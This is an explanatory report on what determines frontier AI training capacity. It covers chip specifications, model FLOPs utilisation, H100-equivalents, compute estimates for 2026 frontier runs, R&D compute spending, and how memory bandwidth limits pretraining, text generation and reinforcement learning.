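# Chip counts, power and cluster design: what determines how much frontier AI training a lab or country can do

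## The parts of a training cluster and how its capacity is counted

Companies train large AI models on clusters, groups of specialised chips that work together on a single model for weeks or months. The most capable models, called frontier models, need tens of thousands of these chips. Access to the chips limits how much training a company or country can do, which is one reason the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Analysts usually state training capacity as a number of chips or as the electrical power of the data centres that house them. Both figures measure equipment, but the amount of training it delivers also depends on memory, networks, software and breakdowns, which waste a share of the chips' computing capacity that varies between systems.

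### From the chip to the cluster

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, which involves multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips are all accelerators. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, describes two core components in its study of Huawei's chips: the logic die, which does the computation, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the logic die, holds the model's numbers and feeds them to the arithmetic units. HBM is a stack of memory dies. Thousands of short, fine wires connect it to the logic die and carry far more data than the connections to ordinary memory on a circuit board.

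Most of the arithmetic happens in units Nvidia calls tensor cores. A tensor core multiplies two small matrices and adds the product to a running total in one instruction, while older units processed numbers one at a time or in rows. The H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 528 tensor cores, according to Nvidia's technical introduction (2022). It has 80 gigabytes of HBM, which it can read or write at 3.35 terabytes per second (its memory bandwidth), according to Nvidia's product page.

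A typical H100 server holds eight H100 chips connected by NVLink, a fast proprietary link. In newer systems, NVLink connects the GPUs across a whole rack. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 has 72 GPUs of a later generation, Blackwell Ultra, and 36 ordinary processors in one liquid-cooled rack. Each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others and receive as much, and all 72 can do so at once. Data that leaves the rack travels over a different network at 100 gigabytes per second per GPU, a ninth of the speed.

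That drop marks the edge of the scale-up domain, the group of chips connected by a system's fastest links. The scale-out network joins these domains into a cluster. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, say the industry has not settled on definitions of these terms. They define a scale-up system by its performance (high bandwidth, with short and predictable delays) rather than by its size or whether it fits in one cabinet. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, for instance, is one scale-up domain of 384 chips in 16 racks.

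### What one training step does

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes them little by little until the model predicts text well. In each step, the cluster processes a large batch of tokens, which are the words or fragments of words that make up the text.

A step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run the batch through the model's layers to predict each next token. The training program compares the predictions with the real text and calculates an error. In the backward pass, the chips go through the layers in reverse and calculate each parameter's gradient, which is how a small change in that parameter would change the error. The forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about six operations per parameter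 per token (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

Most large runs use many copies of the model, each running on its own group of chips with its own share of the batch, so each copy computes different gradients. The groups exchange these gradients over the network and combine them. The chips then use the combined result to make the same update to every copy's parameters, and the next step starts from the new values.

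The network is also busy earlier in the step, because one copy of a large model does not fit on one chip. Xu and colleagues count 16 bytes per parameter for a common training set-up, which covers the parameters, their gradients and the running records needed for the update. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the total is about 6.5 terabytes, equal to the usable memory of 102 H100s. Those chips pass intermediate results to one another throughout the forward and backward passes. A chip sits idle until its input arrives, and in a synchronised run one late exchange can delay the whole step.

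### The capacity identity

Five factors give the useful work that a cluster does:

**useful training operations = number of chips × peak throughput per chip × MFU × productive-time share × seconds**

The first factor is the number of chips in the run, which can be much smaller than the number a company owns. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and they rent chips as well as buying them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore separates the computing power a developer uses from what it owns.

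A chip's peak throughput is the theoretical maximum rate at which it can do arithmetic. It is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition, on decimal numbers.

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the share of that peak used for the arithmetic the model requires while training is running. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) takes the calculation from the 2022 report on PaLM, a Google language model. Engineers multiply the tokens the cluster processes per second by the operations the model needs per token, then divide by the combined peak of all the chips. They do not count extra work, such as repeating a calculation to save memory. MFU differs from the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*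 (2026) points out that a chip waiting for data from memory can show high GPU utilisation while its MFU falls.

MFU depends on which peak is used to calculate it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, reports 558 trillion operations per second on each H100 during training. Dividing that by Nvidia's peak of 989 trillion gives an MFU of 0.56. The paper also cites an estimate that an H100 reaches at most 794.5 trillion even when it only multiplies matrices, and dividing by that figure gives 0.70. Only the 0.56 belongs in the identity, because the identity's second factor is Nvidia's peak.

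The productive-time share accounts for the hours when the run makes no lasting progress. When a chip fails, the run usually stops and engineers restart it from the last saved copy of the model, so the cluster loses the restart time and whatever it had computed since that copy. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese company behind TikTok, calculates the share as accumulated productive training time divided by total elapsed time.

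The loss from warm-up after restarts can be counted in either of the last two shares, but not in both. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady running and 18% averaged over all executed steps, which is lower because it includes the warm-up. The warm-up loss should therefore be counted in the productive-time share only if the estimate uses the 21% figure.

In an example with round numbers, 10,000 chips run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s (close to an H100), and the run has an MFU of 40% and a productive-time share of 90%.

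10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 0.90 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

At its theoretical peak, the cluster could have done 8.6 × 10^25 operations, so 64% of its capacity did not contribute to training the model. Raising model FLOP utilization (MFU) from 40% to 50% would add as much training compute as 2,500 more chips.

The same identity can be used to estimate how many chips a training job needs. Xu and colleagues assume 60 days of training, 15.6 trillion tokens and a single efficiency figure of 40%, and estimate that Llama 3.1 405B would need about 18,500 H100s. Meta reported using more than 16,000, so the estimate has the right order of magnitude, which is all they meant to check. The calculation also shows why clusters are so large, since 102 chips could hold the model but would take decades to train it.

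### Why the number format matters

Chips store numbers in formats of fixed size. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. A shorter format is less precise, but it takes less memory and lets the chip do more operations per second. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The H100's throughput, for example, is 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8.

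Those are dense peaks, which apply to ordinary matrices. Nvidia also advertises sparse peaks, which are twice as high but apply only when the matrices contain zeros in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip work. The H100 product page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for BF16, which is the sparse peak and also equals the dense FP8 peak. Using that figure for ordinary BF16 training overstates the chip's peak speed by a factor of two.

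Comparisons between chip generations can mislead in a similar way. NVIDIA's article on Blackwell Ultra advertises a 7.5-fold increase over the H100, based on 15,000 trillion operations per second in FP4 versus the H100's 2,000 trillion in FP8. With FP8 on both chips, the increase is 2.5-fold. NVIDIA promotes FP4 mainly for inference (running finished models), so the larger ratio is a poor guide to training.

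The choice of number format affects national comparisons just as much. The think tank IFP estimated that, with no chip exports or smuggling, America's lead over China in AI computing power produced in 2026 would be 21-fold if the calculation used FP8 for Blackwell chips and 49-fold if it used FP4.

Total processing performance, which Epoch AI uses in its work on chip prices, partly corrects for differences in number format by multiplying peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. The H100 scores almost the same in BF16 and FP8, but Blackwell Ultra scores 50% higher in FP4 than in FP8 because its FP4 peak is three times as high. In the capacity identity, it is safest to use the peak for the run's actual format and an MFU based on that same peak.

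### The H100-equivalent

Adding up different chips requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak dense 8-bit performance by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch uses 8-bit performance because it understands that major labs now widely train in 8-bit formats. The choice of format rarely changes the ratio much. The table divides the BF16 peaks that Xu and colleagues collected by the H100's BF16 peak, and its last column gives their chip counts for the 60-day Llama run.

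| Chip | HBM (GB) | BF16 peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Peak relative to H100 | Chips for the Llama run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 989 | 1.00 | 18,478 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 | 989 | 1.00 | 18,478 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 | 2,250 | 2.28 | 8,125 |
| AMD MI300X | 192 | 1,307 | 1.32 | 13,983 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 | about 780 | 0.79 | 23,438 |
| Google TPU7x (TPUv7) | 206 | 2,307 | 2.33 | 7,925 |

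The result of the division is only as accurate as the chip specifications used. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists 16-bit figures between 280 and 400 trillion operations per second for variants of Huawei's older Ascend 910B. For the 910C, it reports finding no published 8-bit figure and assumes twice the 16-bit one.

Even when chip specifications are accurate, H100e doesn't account for memory. The H200 counts as exactly one H100, although it has 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth. The omission matters more for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China under export rules that limited arithmetic performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as about 224,000 H100e. Yet the H20 has so much memory bandwidth that it is arguably better than an H100 at serving finished models.

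A count in H100e also leaves out the network and software. Nvidia's H800, another version for China, had roughly the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links between chips, and it still counts as one H100e. Software can have a very large effect. Epoch's study of Huawei cites measurements on a single type of Nvidia rack in which one program for serving models produced nearly five times as many tokens per GPU as another. Those measurements were for inference, and the spread in training may well be smaller.

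People who use the unit know its limits. ChinaTalk lists memory and software among the things the unit leaves out, but still uses it because there is nothing better. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* page introduced a separate index for inference that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. By that index, capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

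### Where the two views part

Analysts who count chips and megawatts are estimating the first two factors of the identity. Power can stand in for chip count because, by Epoch AI's estimate, a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators. A 100-megawatt site could therefore run about 71,000 H100s at 700 watts each. Ranking labs or countries by training capacity on this basis assumes that the remaining factors are similar everywhere, as in the last column of the table, where the Ascend 910C and the H100 are both assigned 40%. The opposing view is that MFU and the productive-time share differ enough between systems to change the ranking. Suppose one cluster has a paper peak 20% above another's, but keeps only 20% of it after both losses, while the other keeps 36%. The second cluster then does 50% more training. To reverse a 20-fold lead in paper peak, however, the later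 factors would have to differ by more than 20-fold. Whether the ranking holds therefore depends on the size of the lead and on how much these factors differ, including whether many weaker chips can do the work of fewer strong ones.

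## How much computation a frontier model needs

Whether a cluster is large enough depends on the size of the job. Two numbers largely fix that size, the parameters a model uses for each token and the tokens it processes in training:

**training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens**

The six operations cover one forward and one backward pass. Active parameters are those used to process a given token, which in a dense model is all of them. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so it can have many more parameters without a proportional increase in computation.

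Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, and Meta published its weights. With the 15.6 trillion tokens that Xu and colleagues used in their estimate, the rule gives:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 37 billion active parameters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts its training at about 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly a tenth of Llama's. Under the rule, that corresponds to about 18 trillion tokens, so the two models processed similar amounts of text, and nearly all of the difference in computation comes from the number of active parameters.

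The rule works best for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Frontier models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good attempts. Generating each token of an attempt takes only a forward pass, about two operations per active parameter, and developers rarely publish how many attempts they generate.

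### Frontier runs in 2026

Labs usually keep the size of their training runs secret. In December 2026, however, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many took considerably fewer. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong.

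The statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted in reply to backslashN. He uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0, which is a guess.

Nesov's revision of an older guess shows how loose such outside estimates can be. He had assumed that the Opus 4 models, a smaller Claude line, had 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, which comes to 3 × 10^26 operations by the rule above. After the disclosure he moved to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, which comes to about 7 × 10^25. Both sets of assumptions had seemed compatible with Anthropic's prices for the models, but the resulting compute estimates differ by a factor of about four.

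Figures for other labs are less firm. Epoch AI estimates that training o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, took 4 × 10^25 operations, but calls the number speculative. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions a trend of four- to fivefold annual growth in the computation used for frontier runs, though there is little data on closed models after early 2025. Two years of such growth from o1's figure would give between 6 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations for a frontier run in 2026.

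Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to distrust that kind of extrapolation, though perhaps less so for its competitors' models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the size of the company's training runs. He also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. If so, a rival's model of the same quality took more computation.

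The table converts these sizes into chips, assuming a 90-day run in BF16 with an MFU of 40% and a productive-time share of 90%.

| Training job | Operations | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 4 × 10^24 | 1,400 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (from the rule) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 13,700 |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models (Kaplan) | 10^26 | 36,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10^26 | 108,000 |
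| Anthropic's next, larger pretraining run (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10^27 | 542,000 |

A developer short of chips can train for longer, up to a point. Epoch AI found that the time frontier language models spend in training has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. But runs longer than about nine months probably make no economic sense, because a team that waits can start with better chips and methods. A nine-month run of 10^26 operations would still need about 12,000 H100s.

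### One run and the rest of the fleet

Suppose a lab trains one model on 100,000 H100-equivalents at an MFU of 40%. The chips do 100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40, or about 4 × 10^19, useful operations per second. They reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the cluster is productive 90% of the time, the run takes a little over 32 days.

Leading labs have many times that number of chips. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e, Anthropic to a million or more, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to 600,000 to 700,000. The run would occupy 6% of OpenAI's fleet for a month. A million H100e working at the same efficiency all year could complete more than 100 such runs.

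Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a training run by multiplying its chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 40% MFU, a run of 10^26 operations would take 70 million H100-hours and cost between $105 million and $210 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. The run would cost about 1% to 2% of that quarterly bill.

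The 29-day estimate assumes 40% MFU throughout, which is optimistic for reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and far less for reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning is mostly generating text, and memory often limits how fast that runs. A count of operations therefore understates how long a modern run occupies its chips. If reinforcement learning made up a fifth of the operations and ran at 10% MFU while the rest ran at 40%, the job would take 47 days, half of them spent on reinforcement learning.

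Even so, other work must be using most of the fleet, and much of that work is research: experiments at various scales, runs that produce synthetic training data, and models that a company trains and never releases. Denain and Wu compared spending on the final runs of released models with all spending on research and development (R&D) compute at three companies. For OpenAI in 2024, final runs made up 9.6% of about $5 billion in R&D compute spending. For the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, which spent $216 million and $141 million over later 12-month periods, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. MiniMax's share is the least certain, since about 40% of its final-run spending is an estimate for one video model. Without its video models, the share falls to about 12%.

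These are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments tend to use chips less fully. Jobs fail, and work pauses while engineers debug.

Serving users takes another large part. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. If Anthropic's final training runs took a tenth of its R&D compute, as OpenAI's had the year before, they made up about 6% of its total compute spending. That figure combines data from two companies and two years, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

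More recent estimates from Anthropic cover the single week of 13 to 20 July 2026, when research done by AI systems took about 12% of its R&D compute and safety work about 6% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

### Three meanings of training capacity

"Training capacity" can mean the largest single run a lab can complete, the number of runs and experiments it can complete in a year, or its total compute for all purposes. The same fleet of chips can rank high on one of these measures and low on another.

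Cluster design matters most for the largest single run. Every chip works on the same model and must keep exchanging data with the others, so slow links and breakdowns affect the whole job. A company with a million chips split evenly across 20 sites may be unable to use more than 50,000 of them for one run, unless it can make the sites work together.

The number of runs and experiments a lab can do in a year depends much less on having one big cluster. An experiment of 10^24 operations takes 2,000 H100s about two weeks at 40% MFU. A lab with 100,000 H100s could run 50 of these at once, and it would hardly matter whether the chips were in one building or ten, though each group of 2,000 would still need good links between its chips. Larger clusters still help somewhat, because a method that works in a small model can fail in a big one, and finding out takes a big experiment.

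Total compute includes inference, where each copy of a model runs on a small group of chips and exchanges little data with other copies. The network that joins thousands of chips matters least for inference, but memory bandwidth matters a great deal. Counts of chips or megawatts are most useful for estimating total compute and least useful for estimating the largest single training run, though people often use them for the latter.

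### Whether a modest run makes extra chips unimportant

In April 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited the size of a single training run to argue for selling chips to China. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. In the interview *Jensen Huang*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether chip sales would help China train such a model. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it", and that China had plenty of such capacity. He said that Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, and that China had already passed whatever threshold Patel was worried about.

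Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but Anthropic's later disclosure makes his premise more plausible. Anthropic gives no figure for Mythos itself, but if Mythos took about as much compute as Nesov guesses Fable did, 108,000 H100s, a small part of what the largest labs have, could have trained it in 90 days.

Patel replied that there is no decisive threshold and that "any marginal compute is helpful". Labs with more compute reach a dangerous capability sooner, which gives defenders time to fix their software before others catch up. They can also run more copies of a model, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

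The spending figures support Patel on this point. A lab has to find out what works before it starts a final run, and OpenAI spent about nine times as much on that search and other R&D as on the final runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, writes that researchers who lack compute cannot discover which of their ideas are good. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. With equal labour, ten times the compute would make progress 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, so the 2.8 is an illustration, but with any positive exponent on compute, extra chips still help after a lab has enough for one frontier run.

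A follower can skip part of the search by copying. Epoch AI notes that several labs produced reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute, and that developers can also train on a stronger model's outputs. Its author guesses, with low confidence, that training on outputs cuts a follower's compute needs several-fold, but by less than the tenfold gap between the poorer labs and the leaders. MiniMax and Z.ai could learn from the leaders' models but still used most of their R&D compute for work other than final training runs.

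### A threshold that moves

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Kaplan and McCandlish both attribute much of the recent progress to them. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026, after Anthropic had pretrained Fable 5.0, cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. On his figures, a model as good as Fable 5.0 would now take 10^26 operations instead of 3 × 10^26, and a 90-day run would need 36,000 H100s instead of 108,000.

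This complicates any rule that uses a fixed number of operations to decide which models are powerful. BackslashN saw Anthropic's disclosure as a problem for proposed international agreements to monitor large clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train powerful models. McCandlish drew a similar conclusion about regulation. Anthropic treated 10^26 operations as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家. About 3,600 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in 90 days.

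Whoever has the largest cluster can use the same methods, and some of them, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, bring larger gains at larger scale. Leading labs can therefore use the computation they save to train a better model instead of a cheaper one. Nesov expects the larger pretraining run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027 to take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, five times his figure for Fable 5.0. Training the next frontier model may take half a million H100s, even though matching last year's best keeps getting easier for a lab with a modest cluster.

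## How memory limits the arithmetic a chip can use

The chip counts so far assume an MFU of 40%. Whether a chip can reach that depends first on its memory, because the arithmetic units can only work on numbers fetched from HBM. Some parts of training use each number thousands of times after fetching it, but others use it only once or twice, and during those the chip spends nearly all its time moving data.

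### The roofline model

Engineers estimate this limit with the roofline model. Memory bandwidth multiplied by arithmetic intensity (the operations a computation does for each byte it moves) gives the fastest rate at which memory can keep the arithmetic units supplied. A chip cannot exceed that rate or its own peak, so the lower of the two is the ceiling:

**attainable throughput = the smaller of peak throughput and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)**

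The H100 can do 989 trillion BF16 operations per second and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second to and from memory. A computation with an intensity of 10 operations per byte can therefore run at no more than 33.5 trillion operations per second, about 3% of the peak. At an intensity of 100, the ceiling is 34%. The ceiling reaches 100% at an intensity of 295, which is the chip's peak throughput divided by its memory bandwidth, and raising intensity further does not increase it.

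Some manufacturers' figures need converting before the division. NVIDIA lists 360,000 trillion BF16 operations per second for a rack of 72 B300s (Blackwell Ultra GPUs). That is a sparse peak, which is twice the dense one, so the dense peak is 2,500 trillion per chip. Huawei's *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Eric Xu, 2025) gives a total of 300,000 trillion for 384 Ascend 910C chips, or about 780 trillion each. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists the 910C's memory bandwidth as 3.2 terabytes per second. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports each speed both per chip and per unit of peak throughput. Dividing the first by the second gives an 8-bit peak of about 1,500 trillion for the 910C, close to Epoch AI's assumption that the 8-bit peak is double the 16-bit one. In the table, the Ascend 950DT's BF16 rate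 is assumed to be half the FP8 rate Xu gave.

| Chip | BF16 peak (trillion/s) | 8-bit peak (trillion/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | BF16 crossover (operations per byte) | 8-bit crossover (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 295 | 591 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 8 | 313 | 625 |
| Ascend 910C | about 780 | about 1,500 | 3.2 | 244 | 470 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 500 | 1,000 | 4 | 125 | 250 |

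The 950DT has a lower crossover than the B300 because its peak is a fifth as high while its bandwidth is half as high, so the lower crossover does not make it a better chip. The crossover is higher in 8-bit formats, but memory does not become a worse problem there as long as all of a computation's data is in the shorter format. Eight-bit numbers take half as many bytes, which doubles the computation's intensity.

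Over the long run, arithmetic throughput has grown faster than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, write that the 64-bit throughput of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their bandwidth rose only 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep growing. It barely grew between the H100 and the B300, as bandwidth rose 2.4-fold and BF16 throughput 2.5-fold. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, whether the gap grows depends on the number format. Nvidia's preliminary specifications imply a crossover of 182 in BF16, well below the H100's, but 795 in FP8.

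### Why large matrix multiplications suit these chips

Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MKN operations. In BF16 each number occupies two bytes, so reading the two inputs and writing the result moves 2(MK + KN + MN) bytes. Dividing the first by the second gives the intensity:

**arithmetic intensity in BF16 = MKN ÷ (MK + KN + MN)**

For square matrices of width n, the intensity is n/3 operations per byte. At a width of 8,192, that is about 2,730, nine times the H100's crossover. Doubling the width multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data only by four, so larger matrices need less data moved per operation.

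The formula assumes that each number is fetched from HBM only once. The memory on the logic die is too small to hold such matrices whole, so software has to cut them into tiles and reuse each tile as much as possible before fetching the next. This is harder on some chips than on others. According to *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on Huawei's older Ascend 910A, software on that chip must manage every movement of data itself, with no hardware cache to make up for badly chosen tiles.

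Good software gets close to a chip's peak throughput. On one of the 910C's two logic dies, Zuo and colleagues ran large 8-bit multiplications at 77% to 83% of peak. They report memory traffic of 195 to 327 gigabytes per second, at most about a fifth of the die's share of the chip's memory bandwidth. Those traffic figures match the formula so closely that they may have been calculated from the matrix sizes and running times, not measured directly. Either way, the die could not have run that fast if memory had been holding it back.

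### Pretraining and text generation

In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. If 8,192 tokens pass through a layer whose weights (parameters) form an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, the intensity is the 2,730 calculated above. The backward pass consists of similar multiplications, so arithmetic is the limit for most of pretraining. Some steps, such as rescaling intermediate results and updating the parameters, do only a few operations per number, so bandwidth limits them. Attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, also need exponentials, which other units on the chip compute. Exponentials can slow attention down, so NVIDIA doubled the B300's speed at them. The roofline's two numbers don't include this limit.

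When a model generates text, each new token depends on the one before, so the chip produces the tokens of an answer one at a time. For each token, the chip reads every active parameter and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. In the formula, M falls from 8,192 to 1 and the intensity falls to about one operation per byte, so an H100 can reach only a third of 1% of its peak arithmetic speed. A model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes in BF16. An H100 needs 4.8 milliseconds to read that much data, while the arithmetic would take 0.016 milliseconds. Memory reads therefore limit one H100 to about 210 tokens per second when it generates a single answer with this model.

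The usual remedy is batching. If the chip writes many answers together, each parameter it reads serves all of them, so a batch of 100 answers has an intensity of nearly 100. A batch of about 300 would bring the H100 to its crossover in BF16, but several things make that hard to reach:

- Attention uses stored results for every earlier token, known as the key-value (KV) cache. Each answer has its own cache, so batching does not spread the cost of reading it, and long answers leave less room for other answers in memory.
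- Mixture-of-experts models divide the batch. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in a layer, so an expert sees on average one token in 32. Giving each expert 295 tokens takes a batch of about 9,400.
- Users want quick replies, and a larger batch makes each token take longer. Zuo and colleagues generated 1,943 tokens per second on each 910C when a token could take up to 50 milliseconds, but only 538 when the limit was 15.

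Before generating a response, a model reads the user's prompt in a stage called prefill. All the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so prefill resembles the forward pass of pretraining. Zuo and colleagues processed 6,688 tokens per second on each 910C chip in prefill. If we count two operations per active parameter and ignore attention, the chip used about 33% of its 8-bit peak in prefill, compared with 10% when generating with the same model under the 50-millisecond limit.

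Software can come close to the memory bandwidth that manufacturers state. When memory limited the attention calculation, Huawei's program used 84% of the 910C's bandwidth and DeepSeek's used 90% of the H800's.

### Reinforcement learning brings generation into training

Each step of reinforcement learning begins with the model writing a set of answers, one token at a time. A reasoning model's answers can run to thousands of tokens.

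*Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports how long each stage of reinforcement learning took for an eight-billion-parameter model learning mathematics on 32 Blackwell GPUs. An average step took 185 seconds, of which generation took 134 (72%) and the update took 31. Another stage passed the finished answers through the model to recalculate the probability of each token. This stage needs about the same arithmetic as generation, but the tokens already exist, so the chips can process them together. It took 18 seconds, less than a seventh as long as generation. Bandwidth may not explain the whole difference, because the two stages run on different software and some chips sit idle near the end of generation.

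Other measurements are similar. Generation took 65% of training time on average across four algorithms in *SRT* (2026) and 64% of step time for a seven-billion-parameter model in *EfficientRollout* (2026). In *TAILROLL* (2026), with answers capped at about 16,000 tokens, generation took 1,946 seconds of a 3,135-second step, or 62%. In *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026), the share ranged from 64% to 82% and rose with the maximum answer length. These papers all propose ways to speed up generation, which gives their authors a reason to test workloads where it is slow. The models in the first three studies had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the shares at frontier labs could be quite different.

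A few long answers account for much of the time. In one *EfficientRollout* test, half the answers were complete after 13 seconds and 99% after 30 seconds, but the last one took 88 seconds. As answers finish, the batch shrinks and arithmetic intensity falls. A chip that started with 300 answers and has three left produces three tokens per pass through the weights instead of 300.

Labs can hide some of this by generating answers and updating the model at the same time on different chips. When Iso and colleagues used 48 GPUs for generation and 16 for updates, the update GPUs waited only about 10 seconds in a 75-second step. But generation still occupied three-quarters of the chips. The answers also come from a slightly older version of the model, which can make learning less effective.

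Speculative decoding eases the memory limit because each reading of the weights can yield several tokens. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. In the 185-second step, this cut generation from 134 seconds to 87. With drafts of seven tokens instead of three, generation was slower than with no drafts, because the extra checking took more time than the drafts saved.

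### Memory capacity as a separate limit

Memory capacity determines how many chips it takes to hold one copy of a model. Xu, Su and colleagues' method, which gave 102 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, treats about 80% of each chip's memory as usable. For the same model, it gives 64 Ascend 910Cs, 57 Ascend 950DTs or 29 B300s.

Using more chips per copy sends more data across the links between them and can lower the intensity of the work on each chip. Suppose engineers cut the 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix into eight vertical slices and give one to each of eight chips. With 8,192 tokens, the intensity on each chip falls from 2,730 to 819, still well above the H100's crossover. With 64 slices it falls to 124, and memory limits even pretraining. Engineers can avoid slicing so finely by giving different layers to different chips, but those chips must then pass results from layer to layer.

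The same applies to finished models. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form. That is slightly more than a server with eight H100s can hold, but three B300s could hold the weights. NVIDIA advertises this as an advantage of the B300, since splitting a model across fewer GPUs reduces overhead. Huawei does the opposite to combine the bandwidth of many chips. Zuo and colleagues spread DeepSeek-R1 over as many as 320 dies (160 chips), with one expert per die. This works only if the network is fast enough to carry tokens to the right experts and back.

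Reinforcement learning makes memory capacity even scarcer. *NgramRL* (2026) describes how the model, its gradients, the optimiser's records and the KV cache share the same GPU memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, training an eight-billion-parameter model takes 128 gigabytes before it generates any answers. If the same chips also generate the answers, the KV cache has to fit in the memory that is left. With a smaller cache, the chips can generate fewer answers at a time, which lowers arithmetic intensity, so a shortage of capacity makes the bandwidth limit worse.

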